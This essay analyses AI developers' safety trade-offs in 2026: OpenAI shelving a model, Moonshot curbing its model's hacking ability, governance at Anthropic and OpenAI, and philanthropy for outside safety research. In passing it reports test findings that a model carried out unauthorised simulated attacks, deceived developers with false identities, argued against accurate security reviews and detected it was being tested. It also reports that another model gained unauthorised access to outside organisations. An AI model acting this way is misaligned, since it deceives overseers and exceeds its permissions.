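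Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that OpenAI lost a flagship launch just before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months. Scrapping the model may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's other troubles using revenue figures alone.

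The delay was easier to accept because OpenAI still had a new product to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The company also kept the base model, the expensive starting point for further training, for use in later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision is decent evidence that the safer choice is sometimes also more profitable, but weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit.

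The decision also left GPT-6 Astra on sale. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created false identities to deceive software developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it described as real. Astra was therefore a questionable standard for judging the less aligned successor that OpenAI had turned down.

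In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements were slowing its releases. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI had earlier proposed going further, on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the risks before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Rules like these matter more than any single delay because staff can apply them even without press attention.

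### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

In late October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

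The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot could have raised that by 57.5 percentage points but settled for 48, giving up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model is still much better at hacking than the old one. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

Moonshot probably lost few sales. Most customers want a model that writes software, and by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's independent ranking of models with published weights. Security teams that test their own systems had more reason to object. Moonshot may also have had in mind the Chinese government, which a week before the announcement had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment, so Moonshot acted before it had to, but it had good reason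 to expect a rule.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. Like the clause in OpenAI's framework, this limit depends on what rivals release. As other developers publish models that are better at hacking, Moonshot can do the same and stay within its stated aim.

### What can these cases prove?

The delays show that competition does not always override safety, but they are consistent with the more plausible claim that competition makes developers less careful than they would otherwise be. A developer that announced a two-week delay might have waited six months if it had no rivals.

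A count of the known cases would also overstate how often developers choose caution, because they announce delays but rarely disclose skipped tests. Suppose a developer faces 20 conflicts between safety and speed and chooses caution in ten. If outsiders hear about eight of the delays but only two of the shortcuts, the developer will seem to have chosen caution 80% of the time rather than 50%.

The public record also omits some delays, because journalists look for scandals and a developer that works on a model for three more weeks may tell nobody. If holding back a weak model is normal, as Altman suggested, then OpenAI has probably held back others that the public never heard of. These omissions won't fully offset those in the other direction. The shortened tests of 2025 became public only because people involved spoke to a newspaper, while OpenAI described its own pauses in detail on its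 website.

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had few close competitors, and days testing its models two years later, when it had several. This is the nearest thing to observing the same developer with and without rivals, and it supports the claim that competition reduces safety work. But it doesn't show how much of the change competition caused. By 2025 OpenAI also had automated tests, more experience and a much faster series of smaller updates, any of which would have shortened testing to some degree.

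OpenAI began both of its pauses after a model had broken out of its confines, and Moonshot's delay came while its government was drafting restrictions. Developers seem to slow down readily once a danger is visible and people can trace it to them. The public record contains no comparable delay to guard against a danger that nobody has seen yet.

The known delays were also short. OpenAI's pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, although some work stayed on hold for longer. It replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks. Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause of any length, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it. In Gan's model of the race, developers under a common rule take more than four years longer than racing developers to make the same progress. Delays of a few weeks are little evidence of whether any developer would accept one that long.

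### Did richer developers take more care?

OpenAI paused its training and shelved a model, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if having more money made developers more cautious. Anthropic had ample cash and a business that nearly paid for itself, whereas OpenAI was burning cash quickly and struggling to raise more.

This comparison shows that ample funding is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, but it can't establish that poorer developers take more care. OpenAI had suffered the more conspicuous incidents and faced a lawsuit, so another accident could have harmed it more than a delay. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, but the public anger fell mostly on OpenAI. Anthropic may also have had less need to pause if its safeguards were already better.

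A developer's position in the race may affect how it handles safety concerns more than its wealth does. Jackson expects the temptation to ignore those concerns to be strongest at the trailing companies, namely Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. Google and Meta are among the world's richest companies and could afford long delays more easily than OpenAI, but they have less to gain from waiting while they are behind. OpenAI had a month-old flagship on sale when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and a developer trying to catch up would have had no such product to sell in the meantime.

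## Who decides how much a developer spends on safety?

Managers set a developer's safety budget. OpenAI's managers, for example, refused the Superalignment team more compute. Directors and investors rarely decide how many chips a safety team gets, but they can replace the managers, withhold money or penalize a cautious decision.

Investors can influence how much a developer spends on safety in several ways. Shareholders elect directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. A large investor may also get a board seat, where it will hear about a planned delay early and can argue against it. Some investors attach conditions to later payments. Google, for example, tied $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Investors without these rights can sell their shares, which can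 lower the share price. A lower price cuts employees' pay and makes the next funding round more expensive. A developer that needs another round has to offer terms that investors will accept.

### When formal power isn't enough

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control over the company and no duty to earn profits for its investors. They fired Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. After five days the board gave in, and all but one of its members agreed to step down.

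In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that OpenAI's directors endangered investors and defeated their own purpose by firing Sam Altman, since he returned and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left. The directors had the votes to remove him but couldn't run the company without money or staff.

The need for money also changed OpenAI's legal structure. SoftBank lacked the votes to force OpenAI to remove a cap on its investors' profits, but it made new funding conditional on the removal. OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control at the same time. Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no money at stake but whose approval OpenAI needed, limited the change by insisting that the nonprofit keep control. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and left the nonprofit in charge.

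### What does a public benefit corporation owe the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither the statute nor the courts have specified how directors should weigh these three aims when they conflict.

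Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) gives its directors legal cover to approve an expensive delay for safety, and nearly as much cover to reject one. Members of the public couldn't sue them for choosing speed, because a PBC's directors owe legal duties only to the company and its shareholders.

OpenAI's charter is stricter. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director who opposed a delay because it cost too much would break this rule. But the director could argue instead that the delay would hurt the mission by letting a less careful rival take the lead, and a court would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

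Directors of ordinary companies have some freedom too. Fried and Reiter note that managers can get away with sacrificing profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. They can also often defend a delay as protecting the company's long-term value.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains:

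| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
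| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on ordinary matters |

Classes F, T and E carry no claim on profits. The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, two of whom are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

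Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and this number was to grow over time or as Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It would have gained the power to elect a majority in May 2027, but Anthropic's charter brought the date forward once the company had raised $6 billion, so investors' money increased the Trust's power.

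The Trust doesn't manage the company and can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To get a delay, it would need to choose directors who would order one. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and its members also include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that at least one director chosen by the Trust has no visible focus on catastrophic risk. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees.

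In April 2026 Daniela Amodei held one of the four board seats that the Trust fills. If the directors in the other three had wanted a delay that management opposed, they would have been one vote short of a majority. Under the new structure she holds a seat that shareholders elect, so the Trust can fill all four of its seats with people from outside management.

The seven founders decide by majority vote how Founder LLC casts its votes. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. Together, they control about 61% of the votes while owning roughly 9% of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation. Any four of them can therefore win a general shareholder vote, even if the other three and every outside shareholder oppose them.

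A founder loses their place in Founder LLC by dying, leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Founder control starts to end once the number of remaining founders or their successors has been two or fewer for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Until then, two of the last three could direct 50.1% of the vote. Afterwards, the board will split into three groups that come up for election in different years, which makes a hostile takeover harder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The employees' Class E shares expire along with the founders' share, but the Trust's power has no end date.

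The IPO seems to have moved power from investors, who supplied the money, to insiders. Before it, a supermajority of shareholders, of a size Anthropic never disclosed, could amend the Trust and presumably remove the directors the Trust had chosen. Fried, interviewed in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), called this a "kill switch" and expected it to make the trustees back down if investors strongly objected to their plans. The founders and employees together now seem to hold the power to overrule the Trust, and holders of Anthropic's preferred shares have lost the director they used to elect.

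### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the for-profit, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, by a two-thirds vote among themselves. But the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements with the same views, so the other shareholders have little reason to try.

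The Foundation can also veto changes to OpenAI's mission and certain major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and can halt a release even when it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. In principle, the attorneys general can intervene if the committee neglects its job.

On paper, this is a stronger safety power than any in Anthropic's structure, where the Trust has to act through the directors it elects. But when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general require the committee's chair to stay off that board, so at least one person with power over releases is not a company director. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and doubted that its members were any more constrained than those of 2023.

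### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Founders hold most of the power at Google, Meta and SpaceX. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes together through shares with ten votes each. None of the three companies has a trust or nonprofit that elects directors to protect a mission.

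Some AI developers also have advertising, cloud computing or rocket businesses, so a late model threatens a smaller part of their income than it would at a company that sells only AI. Outside investors could not force the founders of these companies to release a model or to delay one.

Founder control helps safety only if the founders care more about it than the investors do, because it can also protect a company from shareholders who want more safety. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

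### Who could order a six-month delay?

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, its safety staff want six more months to test it, and waiting would cost $10 billion in sales.

| Developer | Who could order the delay | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Management or a board majority | A board majority; founders and employees, by overruling the Trust |
| OpenAI | Management, the board or the Safety and Security Committee | The board, unless the committee had ordered the delay |
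| Google | Management or Alphabet's board | The board; Page and Brin, by replacing directors |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk |

Any of the chief executives could order the delay without asking shareholders. The formal rules matter more when the people in charge disagree. If Anthropic's four Trust-elected directors wanted the delay and the founders didn't, the directors could order it, and could replace Dario Amodei if he refused. The founders would need the employees' help to overrule the Trust by voting those four out. The directors could also insist on a release that the founders wanted to delay.

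At OpenAI, the committee could halt the release even if Altman and the rest of the company's board objected. But employees could again threaten to leave, and the committee has no power to keep them. At both companies, staff now have far more equity to lose than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when OpenAI was worth a little over $80 billion.

Anthropic could afford the delay, because the $10 billion in lost sales is about 4% of its cash and available credit after the IPO. OpenAI could also afford it, but the lost sales would add a quarter to the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027, so it would have to raise money from investors sooner. OpenAI's structure gives investors almost no formal power over a safety decision, but OpenAI depends more on investors' money than Anthropic does.

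The power to delay a release also has little effect on research into future models. Managers would still control the budget for both kinds of work, so they could satisfy OpenAI's committee by paying for more tests of the finished model while cutting a project on how later models might deceive their testers.

### Do markets reward safety?

If safer developers earned more, investors would have their own reasons to support a delay. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said it believed that "the market will reward" building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, Wang and Soni report. Business customers might prefer a supplier they trust, and a careful developer should face fewer lawsuits and avoid some costly accidents.

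Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large customers, though that effect is hard to separate from the quality of its models. But Anthropic has also given up some business. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and told investors it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its compute for research and safety. It might also have skipped video because it was short of chips. By November 2026 investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI anyway, so neither choice did lasting damage.

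Share prices offer little direct evidence of whether investors punish developers for poor safety records. Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks, OpenAI's don't trade, and the prices of Alphabet and Meta depend heavily on advertising. Funding deals offer slightly more evidence. Anthropic's shares sold above their estimated price range only four months after it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. OpenAI lowered its target valuation after a summer and autumn of safety incidents, but investors mostly complained about its losses and its revenue figures. If investors punished either company for its safety record, other news hid the effect.

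Gioino describes a much clearer investor reaction to a conflict over a company's mission. In July 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker owned by Unilever, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week and by more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever also warned of rising costs that week, and made an unpopular bid for part of the drug company GSK near the end of the six months. The case still shows why investors fear directors they can't remove. It is weak evidence of how they would react to a safety delay, which most shareholders might accept if they could see the danger.

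Investors react quickly to growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi describes as disappointing by the company's own standards. Prediction markets lowered its expected valuation by about 4% on the news, or $60 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's safety compute in the first half of 2026 cost an estimated $356 million, so doubling it would cost about another $700 million a year, or 0.05% of the valuation. Investors therefore have little reason to oppose a larger safety budget, but they could lose a great deal if a delay let a rival grow faster.

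Investors also bear only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a delay costing $30 billion would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion. They would do better to refuse the delay, even if they judged the risk correctly.

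An index fund might see this differently, because it owns shares across the economy and would also lose money from damage to other companies. But index funds buy Class A shares, and everyone outside Anthropic's founding group together holds only about 39% of the vote.

Insurance could make developers pay for some of this outside harm in advance, if insurers charged careless developers more. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer that covers only the first $10 billion of damage has no financial reason to care whether the total is $20 billion or $2 trillion. Premiums might therefore reward developers for preventing ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but do little to prevent the worst ones.

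Developers that shield themselves from investors may have to accept a lower price for their shares. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a 2024 paper on unequal voting rights, cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with such rights and more once those companies give every share an equal vote. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would also put off some investors. Any such discount did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares above the expected price, but it might matter more to a developer that had to sell shares in a weak market.

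### Why did OpenAI put off its IPO?

Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to Gulf News (2026). His reason is plausible, because managers of a listed company have to publish results every quarter and see its share price every day. They might hesitate to shelve a model the way OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

Two OpenAI investors warned that the company might have to go public below its latest private valuation. Its prospectus would let investors compare its losses with Anthropic's line by line. Fried adds that OpenAI's structure could lower the price investors would pay. If it did, he would expect OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement, which would open the Foundation's safety powers to negotiation.

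OpenAI said in June that a listing might be some way off, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Its models didn't break into Hugging Face until July, so the summer's incidents can't have been the original reason for waiting. Waiting does have a financial cost, since a listing would release $35 billion of Amazon's promised investment. Safety may well have been one of Altman's reasons for the delay, but the financial reasons would probably have been enough by themselves.

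Staying private also did less to free OpenAI from investors than Altman's explanation suggests. OpenAI was asking investors for money while it was pausing training and shelving a model, and it had to accept a smaller round at a lower valuation. Anthropic now faces a daily share price, but it has enough cash to go years without another funding round if it keeps roughly covering its costs.

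## Do high valuations pay for safety work outside the companies?

In January 2026, Forbes estimated that each of Anthropic's seven founders was worth about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). They had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $21 billion by that estimate. At the IPO price ten months later, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A high valuation can create a lot of money for charity, and some of it could pay for research, testing and criticism that no developer controls. But by December 2026, little of it had reached people doing that work.

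### How a share becomes a grant

Before a pledged share can fund a researcher, its owner must be free to give it away, a charity must receive and sell it, and somebody must choose who gets the money. This can take years, and the share price may change a lot in the meantime.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI is still private, so its staff can donate shares only when the company lets them. It allowed donations in 2021 and 2022, but not again until November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months (Storyboard18, *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay*, 2025).

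Some of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor gets a tax deduction when the shares go in, but US law sets no deadline for paying the money out. A share can therefore count as donated for years before any working charity benefits. Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides these funds and works with Anthropic. He told the Associated Press that he expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did.

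Anthropic also matches its employees' share donations. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Protos reports that the lower rate applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. If a longer-serving employee gives 10,000 shares worth $83 each, the charity receives 40,000 shares worth $3.3 million. The match dilutes the other shareholders' stakes. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company, for pledges made before 30 September 2026.

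### How much have Anthropic's shareholders promised?

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. In October the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. With the board's approval, the fund can receive another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The next threshold is $124.50 a share.

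UA.News gives estimates by TechCrunch that assume a share price of about $95. The table converts them to the IPO price of $83 so that they can be compared with the founders' pledge:

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Employees |
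| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Employees |
| **Total** | **About $248 billion** | |

Anthropic's own estimate of the total is higher, at roughly 20% of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Those shares would be worth $300 billion at the IPO valuation.

Anthropic has handed over far less. In October it transferred about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion, to match employees' August donations. That is about 5% of the shares it has set aside for matching. Even so, the $2 billion charge was more than three times the company's operating loss for the third quarter.

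These totals also rise and fall with the market. When Anthropic's shares passed $110 on 1 December, the founders' pledge gained about $36 billion in value in under two weeks, and a fall in the share price would shrink it just as quickly.

None of these donors has to spend the money on safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. The Public Benefit Fund is meant for other things, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups, and Anthropic's main example is helping workers displaced by AI. The fund could support outside safety research, but nothing published so far suggests that this will be a priority.

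Employees look like a more promising source of money for outside safety work. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. But effective altruists also support work on global poverty and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are already preparing for the money. At least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

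### What has OpenAI's foundation given?

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion. If OpenAI's March 2026 round diluted the Foundation like other shareholders, it now owns about 22%, worth roughly $280 billion at the latest valuation, more than double the October figure.

The Foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024 (Almeida, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*). In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). That is about 130 times the 2024 amount, but less than 0.4% of the stake's current value. The Foundation also expects to spend $25 billion "in the years ahead" on curing diseases and on what it calls AI resilience, but it has not published how it will divide the money between them.

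AI resilience covers more than safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, divides it into four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Some months into the work, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. If the money were split equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $33 million. Anthropic spent roughly that much on safety compute every 17 days in the first half of 2026, if safety's share of its compute in July was typical.

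The OpenAI Foundation wants the model safety money to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. These aims are useful because developers have less reason to pay for tests that might embarrass them. But the grants seem to be arriving slowly. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed 163 recipients of $50 million for community services, arts and local journalism. The Foundation's home page still presented Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience.

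### Developers' own grants are much smaller

Developers also pay outside researchers directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in late 2023. Its funding has totalled just over $10 million. In its second round, the fund chose 11 organisations from more than 100 applicants and gave them over $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Their projects included monitors that detect scheming by AI agents and tests of whether agents could help someone cause large-scale harm.

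Other grants are of a similar size or smaller:

| Developer | Grant | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models | 14 projects on economic opportunity and social resilience, including AI safety |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $2 million | Research on AI and children |
| Anthropic | $5 million | Research on AI and users' wellbeing |

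The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) describes one of the 14 projects, which uses AI to analyse how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government. The project may be worthwhile, but it won't help control a misaligned model.

OpenAI and Anthropic also run fellowships for outside safety researchers. Anthropic's gives fellows money, mentors and compute, and they usually publish their results, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). For a junior researcher, the compute and a senior mentor may be worth more than the money.

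Developers often spend more on other causes. Anthropic recently gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, ten times the size of its wellbeing programme. Its Claude Corps places paid fellows with at least 400 nonprofits and gives each nonprofit $10,000 (Fortune, 2026). Those grants alone total at least $4 million, and they help charities use Claude rather than study its risks.

### Could outside organisations spend the money?

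If a tenth of the $248 billion from Anthropic's shares went to safety over 20 years, that would be about $1.2 billion a year, far more than outside safety work has received before. Coefficient Giving, a funder created by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, or about $670 million a year, but most of it went to other causes. In early 2025, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to grant about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. In 2023, the British government announced the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute and put £100 million into it.

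Humanity AI, a broader programme that ten American foundations launched in October 2025, is also smaller, at $500 million over five years. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) lists its priorities as democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, so only a limited part of its $100 million a year is for the kind of safety work discussed here.

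The field doesn't have enough people to use $1.2 billion a year well. About 1,100 people worked full-time on technical safety and related fields in 2025, including those employed by developers. If each cost $300,000 a year, the whole field would cost $330 million, and $1.2 billion would pay for about 4,000 people. Technical safety research has been growing by 21% a year, and at that rate the field would need about seven years to reach 4,000. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit connects funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

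Smaller funding increases would be easier to use. The AI Safety Fund turned down roughly nine out of ten applicants. If half of its roughly 100 proposals were good, funding that half at its average grant would have cost about $23 million. Reviewers may have had good reason to reject most of the proposals they turned down, so these figures are only a rough sign of unmet demand. OpenAI received more than 400 proposals for its 14 projects, but it had invited ideas on economic policy as well as safety.

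Higher pay could also keep experienced researchers in nonprofits. Raising the pay of 200 senior people by $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of the founders' pledge. The raises wouldn't match the largest offers from developers, but they might keep some of the senior supervisors the field lacks most. They are probably the best use of the first large donations.

Outside groups could also buy more compute. A $1 million grant would cover about 55 experiments like the $18,000 study of weak supervisors that Anthropic's agents ran.

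The blogger jefftk argues in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that money for causes linked to effective altruism probably achieves much more if given before the new donors arrive than a few years later. A nonprofit that can afford two senior hires now will be better able to train people when the larger sums come. If it waits for Anthropic's employees to sell their shares in 2027, it will compete for senior staff with every other nonprofit that has new money.

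### Can a critic depend on a developer's shareholders?

Much of the new money for evaluators and critics will come from people who own shares in the companies those groups examine. Suppose a charitable fund holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and pays an evaluator $10 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a report that lowers the share price by 2%, the fund loses $20 million, twice the evaluator's annual grant.

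A donor who cares about safety may welcome even a harsh report. Donors are more likely to prefer cautious organisations from the start than to punish one harsh finding, and evaluators may avoid certain projects without being asked. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, because researchers don't publish the studies they decide not to propose.

The field is so small that the same organisations often appear in different roles. Apollo Research received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped finance. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo and three other evaluators work inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One modest grant from a fund with several donors gives Apollo little reason to protect OpenAI, and the overlap doesn't mean its findings are biased. But an organisation that relied on such grants for most of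 its budget would have more to lose by criticising a donor.

Established foundations can have the same conflict. The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, both members of Humanity AI, bought Anthropic shares alongside the Nathan Cummings Foundation, according to Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024). They hoped to earn a return while supporting a company they considered responsible.

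Selling the shares removes most of the direct financial conflict. If the charitable fund in the example moved its $1 billion into an index fund that held 2% of its money in Anthropic, the same fall in the share price would cost it only $400,000. A donor who can't sell until spring doesn't have this option yet. But selling doesn't change what donors believe. Someone who chose to work at a frontier developer probably thinks that building such models is defensible, and may prefer to fund research that makes them safer over a campaign to stop them.

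An independent foundation between the donor and the evaluator can help, if the donor can't choose recipients or cancel a grant. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise, so it would be more independent if it sold them.

The developers' own charities are much less independent. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund and has yet to publish the fund's rules. The fund's shares in Anthropic won't carry votes, as thezvi notes, so it can't use them to press the company on safety. The OpenAI Foundation shares nearly all its directors with OpenAI. The AI Safety Fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it until the institute began closing down in 2025. The Frontier Model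 Forum, an industry body that the four developers founded, then took over.

Grant terms can give researchers some protection from their funder. Researchers in OpenAI's child-safety programme control their own conclusions and can publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. These terms protect the current study, but not the researchers' chance of another grant. Funding from several rival developers would make researchers less dependent on any one of them. An evaluator that gets a quarter of its budget from each of four companies can survive offending one, though all four might dislike a report that calls for stricter regulation.

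Public funding doesn't depend on any one company's share price, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about it. According to Almeida, American research funding faces cuts, freezes and unprecedented political oversight. An evaluator with both public and private funding would be safer than one that relied on either alone.

Donors can fund evaluators, but they can't make a developer give those evaluators access to its models and data. OpenAI is giving its four evaluators access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

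## Could disclosure or common rules protect safety spending?

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on, even if it lets in many evaluators. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a letter about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

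Disclosure could let a careful developer prove to its rivals that it has slowed down, while a common rule would make the rivals slow down too.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

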